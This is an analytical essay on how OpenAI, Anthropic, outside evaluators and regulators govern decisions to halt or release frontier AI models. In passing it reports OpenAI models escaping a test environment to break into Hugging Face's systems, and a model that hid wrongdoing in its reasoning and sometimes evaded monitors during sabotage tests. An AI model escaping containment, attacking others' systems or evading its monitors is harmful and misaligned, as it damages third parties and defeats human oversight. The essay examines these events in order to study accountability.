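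Not For Private Gain (2026) also criticized the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. Its September review called the document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. Among other things, the new document omits the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this weaker document. OpenAI writes in it that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

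### What the committee has done

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the following May, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

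This is the best evidence that the committee has this power in practice. But Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept, much as Lohmann's central banker avoids dismissal by giving way early. Holding back the company's best model for months would be a much harder test of the committee's power than asking the company to wait while it finishes some evaluations.

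In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. If the members knew in June and let the tests continue, OpenAI may need a more cautious committee. If they didn't know, more cautious members would have made no difference, and OpenAI needs a better way of getting information to the committee.

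The incident also happened before any release. The memorandum lets the committee oversee development as well as deployment and require "mitigation measures", which might include stopping a test. But the only strong measure it names is halting a release. A committee that mainly reviews finished models will act too late to prevent harm that models cause during training or testing.

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that it was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has ruled on the allegation. Bonta also agreed to oversee OpenAI's restructuring and had relied on the company's promises.

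Several weeks after the incident, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, a model that hadn't been involved. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

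Someone had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour made up for its being harder to monitor. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. It also broke safety restrictions less often. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task.

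OpenAI had no ready standard for that judgment. The Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without having made that update. A delegate is supposed to fill this kind of gap. But neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions the committee, so they don't show whether it approved the release, asked for changes or only heard a briefing.

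It is equally hard to tell who made the later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gives it as an example of how "we" hold back models that need more time to meet its safety standards, and "we" could mean management, the committee or both. The company also describes earlier pauses as its own. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some research with its most capable models until the work met stricter security standards. It paused training and evaluation again in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to its 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*.

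These pauses show that management will sometimes stop without being ordered to. They are weak evidence about the committee, because managers may have been following their own judgment or may have expected the committee to object. In the same essay, OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A committee that cares only about the mission will share that concern, since a halt does humanity little good if a more reckless company releases a similar model.

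### Choosing a more cautious member

On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, the nonprofit added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

In explaining its choice, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, wrote that Christiano takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. These reasons fit the choice of a conservative delegate. Rogoff suggested judging a central banker's preferences by career and past statements, and the Foundation seems to have judged Christiano's in much the same way. Christiano also has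 technical expertise, so if the committee becomes stricter, outsiders won't easily know whether his caution or his expertise is the reason.

According to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined it as well. Being an observer gives him less power in the company but more independence, since he can hear what its directors hear without being one of them.

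The effect of one cautious member depends on the committee's voting rule, which isn't public. Suppose the four earlier members remain and the committee decides by simple majority. If a halt needs a majority, three of the four had to support it before Christiano arrived, and now he needs only two of them to join him. If a release needs a majority, two of the four could already block it. Blocking it now takes two of them plus Christiano, so his vote makes blocking no easier. Under that rule, he would have to influence decisions by asking questions and persuading colleagues.

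Christiano kept his role as a government adviser but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. Few people have his experience, so strengthening a company's committee by appointing one of them can leave a public body with less expertise.

### Shared directors and missing staff

Christiano's appointment also met a requirement of the restructuring, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, notes that he joined about six weeks before the deadline and suggests that the appointment may have been a public-relations move. That may be so, but his vote counts the same regardless of why he was appointed.

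The page's stronger point is that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too. They include three of the safety committee's five members, if its membership hasn't changed. These directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide about safety, but in company board meetings they are expected to help the business grow. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on their duties, which may remind them of this conflict but can't remove it.

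Not For Private Gain adds that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. A customer that wants the newest model has a reason to prefer an early release, while a safety committee needs the opposite bias. Such ties don't show that anyone has voted improperly, and directors with industry experience may understand a model's uses and risks better than outsiders would.

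The shortage of staff may matter more. All the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so he may still see a role for the nonprofit in oversight. But part-time directors without their own staff would have to rely mostly on tests that the company chose and explained.

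On paper, the nonprofit can fix this. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to lend it staff, models and other resources for free, and if the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the board would have to request the resources, and most of its members are also responsible for the company's costs. Borrowed employees would know the models well, but they would be reviewing their own colleagues' work and might expect to return to their old jobs.

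In November OpenAI announced agreements that will give four outside groups access to its unreleased models, training data and researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The groups' reports could give the committee a source of information that doesn't depend on management, if the committee has the time and skill to use them.

OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due soon when the coalition Not For Private Gain wrote its review in September 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The coalition wants the report to cover how often the committee has delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and when it learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a rival.

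OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would give many more people a financial interest in early releases. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to any material reduction in its special voting rights over the company. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum number of days for that notice.

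## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

OpenAI's safety committee can hold up a particular model. At Anthropic, management has instead shared its judgment with an officer of the company, who under the Responsible Scaling Policy has helped the chief executive judge how dangerous each model is. Anthropic's shareholders also delegate. They would otherwise elect the whole board, but a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors.

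The officer sees the evidence but works for the company that wants to sell the model. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they don't make decisions about models themselves. They choose directors, who oversee the chief executive.

### An officer who is also an owner

Under version 2 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were strong enough. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but neither body had to agree.

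The same two people could propose changes to the policy, including to the thresholds they had to apply. The board decided whether to approve the changes after consulting the trust, which had no vote.

If both had to agree before a release, the officer provided a second check, but one that helps little if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each had more than 240 million shares, including some stock options, at the end of September 2026. At Anthropic's IPO price that November, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would still leave each of these two with about $4 billion.

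A large shareholding doesn't prove that an officer will be lenient. The founders left OpenAI in 2020, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that they have at times diverged from other companies to pursue their own view of AI safety. A founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than a hired compliance officer can. Boeing's representatives worried about pay and lay-offs, but someone with $20 billion is unlikely to worry about either. Still, such an officer is at most independent of the chief executive, and has a stake in the company's success.

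### When a finding no longer forces a pause

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, changed the consequences of judgments like the officer's. It replaced the implied promise to pause with public goals and regular risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and defends its precautions.

Suppose that a pause would hurt Anthropic's business ten times as much as publishing bad news and adding some safeguards. If a finding of danger forces a pause, colleagues have a strong reason to argue against it. If it forces only disclosure and safeguards, they have a tenth as much reason. With less of the pressure that Karnofsky described, people should report their findings more honestly. But the person who approves a risk report also gains discretion, because they can describe a serious danger accurately and still recommend carrying on without breaking a promise.

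Outsiders then have a harder job, because anyone can see that a company has broken a promise to pause, but it takes expertise to show that a published argument for continuing is weak. Outside review of the reports therefore matters more than it did before.

A voluntary pause may also have become less likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the company will not slow AI development unilaterally and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. He also reads its business plan as depending on AI that helps build better AI, since Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. An officer who wanted to stop such work would be asking the company to give up the central part of its plan.

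### A shareholder that cannot profit

In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. When Anthropic explained its trust in 2023, it argued that this leaves out the public. Customers and suppliers can bargain over how a company treats them, but people who live near a polluting factory usually have no contract with it. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on such outsiders, including national security risks and threats to humanity.

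Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale to illustrate the difference this can make in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but their duty to shareholders required them to sell because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

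But they would have had little incentive to do so if shareholders alone could dismiss them. Anthropic therefore created a class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust run by five people with no financial interest in the company. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trust elect and remove directors. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business.

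The share of the board elected by the trust grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money, and was to reach a majority within four years. This is contingent control in which success shifts power to the trust, whereas in venture capital contracts founders usually gain control as the company does better. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one can do more harm to outsiders and so needs more checks. Hart had worried that founders would not work for success if it would cost them their jobs, but Anthropic's founders kept their jobs.

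Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management doesn't pick replacements. But one year is very short compared with a Federal Reserve governor's 14, and a trustee who falls out with the other four could soon lose their seat. A body that chooses its own members may also drift from its purpose without outsiders noticing. One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

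### The majority and the empty seat

The trust reached its majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, the board then had seven members. Besides Narasimhan, the trust had appointed the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and the software executive Jay Kreps. The other three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

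By October 2026 the trust had lost this majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, went through the company's charter and found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. Jay Kreps was no longer listed as a director. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie between them, for example over whether to release a model.

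Even with every seat filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four agree. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a halt, all four would support it only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The real chance of a majority for a halt could be much higher, since directors discuss such decisions and one of the other three might join them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The trust fills its own seats, so management can't keep one empty the way a President can at a federal agency, but the trust still loses its majority of sitting directors during a slow search for a new one.

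### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic went public soon afterwards. It set the share price at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at that price. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, reported a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion and a private sale of a further $26 billion in shares.

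The prospectus divides votes from money to an unusual degree.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
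| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Public investors therefore can't elect any director against the founders' wishes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that these investors cannot change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote". The founders hold this power but own only about 9 per cent of the company, based on their shareholdings and the $1.5 trillion valuation.

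The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share, so any four of the seven control it. This spreads power more widely than at a company with one dominant founder. If each founder were wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because two of them are siblings and some of the group have known each other for more than a decade.

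International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the arrangement ends after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without paying for them. Until the number drops below three, each remaining founder has one vote, so as few as two people could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

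According to a Reuters story on the news site KSL, once the founders' share has gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This arrangement insulates directors, and companies once used it to slow hostile takeovers. It has fallen out of favour because it also makes directors slower to respond to shareholders.

The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. That status, written for companies with a controlling owner, exempts Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee, where she helps choose nominees for the board that is supposed to oversee her.

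The board also has a safety and risk committee, consisting of Narasimhan and Liddell as of October. The trust appointed both, so it could replace either if it thought the committee was too lax. Because the committee has only two members, it matters a lot whether a disagreement between them blocks a release or lets it through.

### Whether the trust holds off investors

On paper, investors have little power to make Anthropic choose profit over safety. They elect no directors on their own, and the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned in an earlier draft of its prospectus that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with financial interests, even in the long term.

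Investors can still refuse to supply more money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it had $131 billion in cash before the offering. The public and private share sales bring the cash to about $250 billion, so the rest must come from customers or new investors. In Aghion and Bolton's theory, founders who need more money have to give up more control. Anthropic raised a record sum while giving up very little, partly because investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as it had for sale. If demand were weaker next time, investors could ask for more control, perhaps just when a delayed model had reduced the company's income.

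The public-benefit duty is worded loosely enough that directors can yield to this pressure without breaching it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in choosing how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". She asked whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their own. Directors have no measure of public benefit comparable to the share price that shareholders can follow every day, much as regulators have none for financial stability.

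### Who could remove the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. In the 2023 design, the trustees would agree on most changes with the board or the other shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would increase as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and mistakes would matter more.

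This provision led critics to ask whether the trust could restrain the people who could dissolve it. The answer depends on how large the supermajority is and who must be part of it. Before the listing, loops found no provision in the charter for overriding the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. Loops inferred that the means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

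Three weeks later, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The prospectus gives employees a special share that votes only on limited matters. Overruling the trust could be one of them, but the share's existence doesn't establish that it is, or how many employees would have to agree.

If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can't remove the trust without the founders, so it is well protected from the people it was most obviously meant to resist. Its protection from the founders depends on the employees. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and some probably joined for that reason. But many of them also own shares and would lose a lot of money in a long halt, so they are a weaker check on the founders than people with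 no stake in the outcome would be.

The trust may still be useful even though it can be overridden, since in Jensen's model even a modest deterrent to interfering gives a delegate some protection. Overruling a trust of respected outsiders would embarrass Anthropic badly, especially now that its shares trade publicly. But if the founders and staff were ready to overrule the trustees, the trustees might give way first, as the central banker does in Lohmann's model.

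The trust should become stronger when the founders leave, since their special share and the employees' share disappear together. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Waiting until then to strengthen the trust makes sense if the founders are the main safeguard and the trust is insurance against their successors. Anthropic seems to see it that way, since its prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement makes much less sense if the danger is that the founders will choose differently when a halt becomes expensive. They could do so even if they are sincere now, just as Kydland and Prescott's planner makes a promise sincerely and later breaks it.

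Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the trust's stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Those provisions give directors a lot of discretion, so the public would then depend heavily on who the directors were.

### Choosing directors or judging models

Mowshowitz also criticizes the trust for looking like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. A trust could be independent, secure and well run and still have little effect on whether a dangerous model gets released.

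The limits on the trust's formal powers support his view. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, persuade their directors or replace them, and hope that the new majority gave the order. This could take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day. Replacing directors over one model would also be a drastic step, and OpenAI's board found in 2023 that such steps can be hard to carry through.

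The choice of trustees supports the same conclusion. The original five included Christiano, an alignment researcher. In October 2026 Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined the trust, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He serves with Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. These people know a lot about running institutions under pressure, and Bernanke led the kind of central bank Rogoff had in mind. But they are known for work outside AI safety, so they would probably need help to challenge a technical argument that a model is safe.

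Anthropic expected the trustees to deal mainly with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. It never intended the trust to intervene in everyday decisions. Shah, too, describes the trust's role as appointing directors who will balance the company's duties responsibly. On this view, the trust should pick directors with the right leanings and leave decisions about the models to them.

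This is a reasonable division of labour if the directors understand the evidence and lean towards caution. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what a strict regulator demands. But he learned it as an applicant, and he used to chair the drug industry's trade association. Rogoff advises judging candidates by their careers, but Narasimhan's career could make him either an unusually careful director or one who knows the burdens of caution and resents them.

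CNA reports that the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. This informal role could give it what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, if the trustees were well informed and management trusted them. The trustees can change a decision without winning a board vote if the chief executive listens to them, but outsiders can't easily tell how often he does.

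The well-known decisions don't show the officer or the trust blocking management. The chief executive took part in Anthropic's 2025 decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so nobody overruled him. The trust has appointed directors, but that doesn't show it has opposed a particular release. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's committee twice asked for a delay is weak evidence of a working check, but it is stronger than either Anthropic example.

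The public might never learn of a refusal. An officer can talk the chief executive out of a release in a private meeting, and directors may vote more cautiously because they know the trust can remove them. Anthropic could disclose some of this in its risk reports by stating how often the officer or the trust asked for a delay, how long each delay lasted, and whether the model changed as a result.

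## Judging AI danger: developers, outside evaluators or governments

Everyone with formal power to stop a release at OpenAI or Anthropic works for the company or sits on a body tied to it. Outsiders have begun to help judge how dangerous AI models are, but so far they mostly gather and publish evidence. The value of their involvement depends on which part of the judgment they are given, because determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes several decisions, and different people could make each one.

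### Five rights inside one finding

Suppose a developer worries that its model could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. Somebody has to set a threshold, for example that the model is too dangerous if novices who use it complete a laboratory task twice as often as novices who have only the internet. Somebody has to run the trial. In the trial, the model's users succeed 1.6 times as often, but there are so few volunteers that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.8. Somebody then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and, if they decide it has, somebody has to order a halt. Later, somebody has to judge whether new safeguards are good enough to lift the halt.

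In this case the interpreter effectively decides whether to halt, because if they report that the model is probably below the line, the person who could order a halt has no reason to do so. Whoever sets the threshold could remove much of that discretion by setting the alarm at 1.5, well below the level they think dangerous. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend safety margins of this kind and want many interested groups to help set the thresholds. But they warn that a model's capability is an imperfect proxy for the risk it poses, and that estimates for rare catastrophes can cover too broad a range to give a clear line. So even if outsiders set the thresholds, the interpreter could still have a lot of discretion.

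It is easy to overlook who has the right to lift a halt, but a developer with that right can obey a rule requiring a pause and resume work a week later.

In practice, developers hold all five rights over their own models and define them loosely. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), and estimated that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would score 54 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Several companies judged their risk relative to their competitors'. If two rivals each allow 10 per cent more danger than the other's latest model poses, the danger they permit more than doubles after eight releases, even though neither company ever seems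 much worse than the other.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all kept the five rights in-house in their 2025 frameworks. Google's internal governance councils reviewed the response when a model set off an alarm. A leadership team at Meta could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks. Stelling and colleagues found an executive risk officer, or something close to one, only at Anthropic, G42, Cohere and Microsoft. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a broader comparison of safety practices, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

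### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. Its work on Anthropic's risk reports is an example of outside evaluation in which the evaluator has the right to interpret the evidence and publish, but not to halt anything.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. One fear is that an AI able to do its developer's research would help build more powerful successors faster than people could check them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers this part of the report. The reviewers saw Anthropic's original version of the report, some unpublished material, and information they had kept from an earlier review.

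Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its own earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

The small sample probably matters more than the miscounted answer. Suppose that 15 people, picked at random from a large staff, all say that a model can't do their job. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 18 per cent of the staff could still think that it can. Counting a sixteenth person's blank answer as a "no" lowers that figure only to 17 per cent.

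METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked what could happen before AI automates research completely. If a model tripled every researcher's speed, the company might make three years' progress in one without replacing any researchers.

The reviewers wrote that they would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if they had seen only the evidence in the report. They accepted it because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

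Some of the reassuring evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, which complicates the case for giving such a reviewer a veto. A reviewer who had to decide before release, and who required the developer to prove its case, might have blocked a model that METR later agreed posed very little of this risk. But a veto might have led Anthropic to prepare a better case, since a company has more reason to run a proper survey if a bad one will delay its product.

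METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of its report. On 8 May, METR published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the expected corrections, and recommended the first review to readers. Companies often fix a document quietly after a reviewer complains. Publishing both reviews means outsiders can still tell how good the original was.

The reviews come late, though. Anthropic published its next report, which was 186 pages long, on 14 August. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its models now did so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure progress. METR published its review of that section on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks later. By then it had also evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.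 A review this slow can improve the next report, but it can't affect a release that has already happened.

Outside evaluators don't automatically have the right to publish either. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, but readers can't know what METR would have written without it.

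### Evaluators inside the building

These reviewers mostly depended on material that companies sent them. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The companies then argued with the evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

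The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But some proposed protections have drawbacks. One idea was to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would keep secrets from passing between companies, but it would also leave evaluators less able to compare companies and more dependent on the one they were in.

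Anthropic's agreement with METR turned out better than those talks suggested. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

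Outsiders who fear losing access have a reason to soften their findings. It helps that, in this case at least, METR criticised Anthropic in May and still received more access in October.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at this level. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more rights after that.

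Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Payment is a harder problem. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but it has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company. A consultant with other business at stake who finds something embarrassing could risk losing far more revenue than the evaluation fee.

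On 16 November, OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each examine a different part of OpenAI's work. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise, as Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

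Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. However, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

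The limits on conversation may do the most damage. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages either. The day before Challenger's launch, the most useful information was the doubts of engineers several levels below the people who could stop it. An evaluator at OpenAI could read every approved document and miss a similar doubt.

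OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information with outsiders. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company which sets different terms for each evaluator has too much influence over their findings. OpenAI hardly needs a power to dismiss evaluators, since their pilots last only weeks or months and it can decline to renew them. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out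 what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but the public may learn of a danger only after OpenAI has dealt with it.

Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The committee has the power to stop a model, which Transluce lacks. An evaluator that reports to someone with that power may prevent more harm than one that publishes freely after the model's release.

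### What officials can require

The European Commission has the strongest legal power among the public bodies and laws considered here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

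| Law or body | What outsiders get | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, tests and outside experts | Can require restriction or recall in the EU |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Audits that the developer must commission | None for the auditor |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Certificates from licensed private bodies | None, since certification is optional |
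| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors | None |
| UK and US institutes | Tests by agreement with the developer | None |
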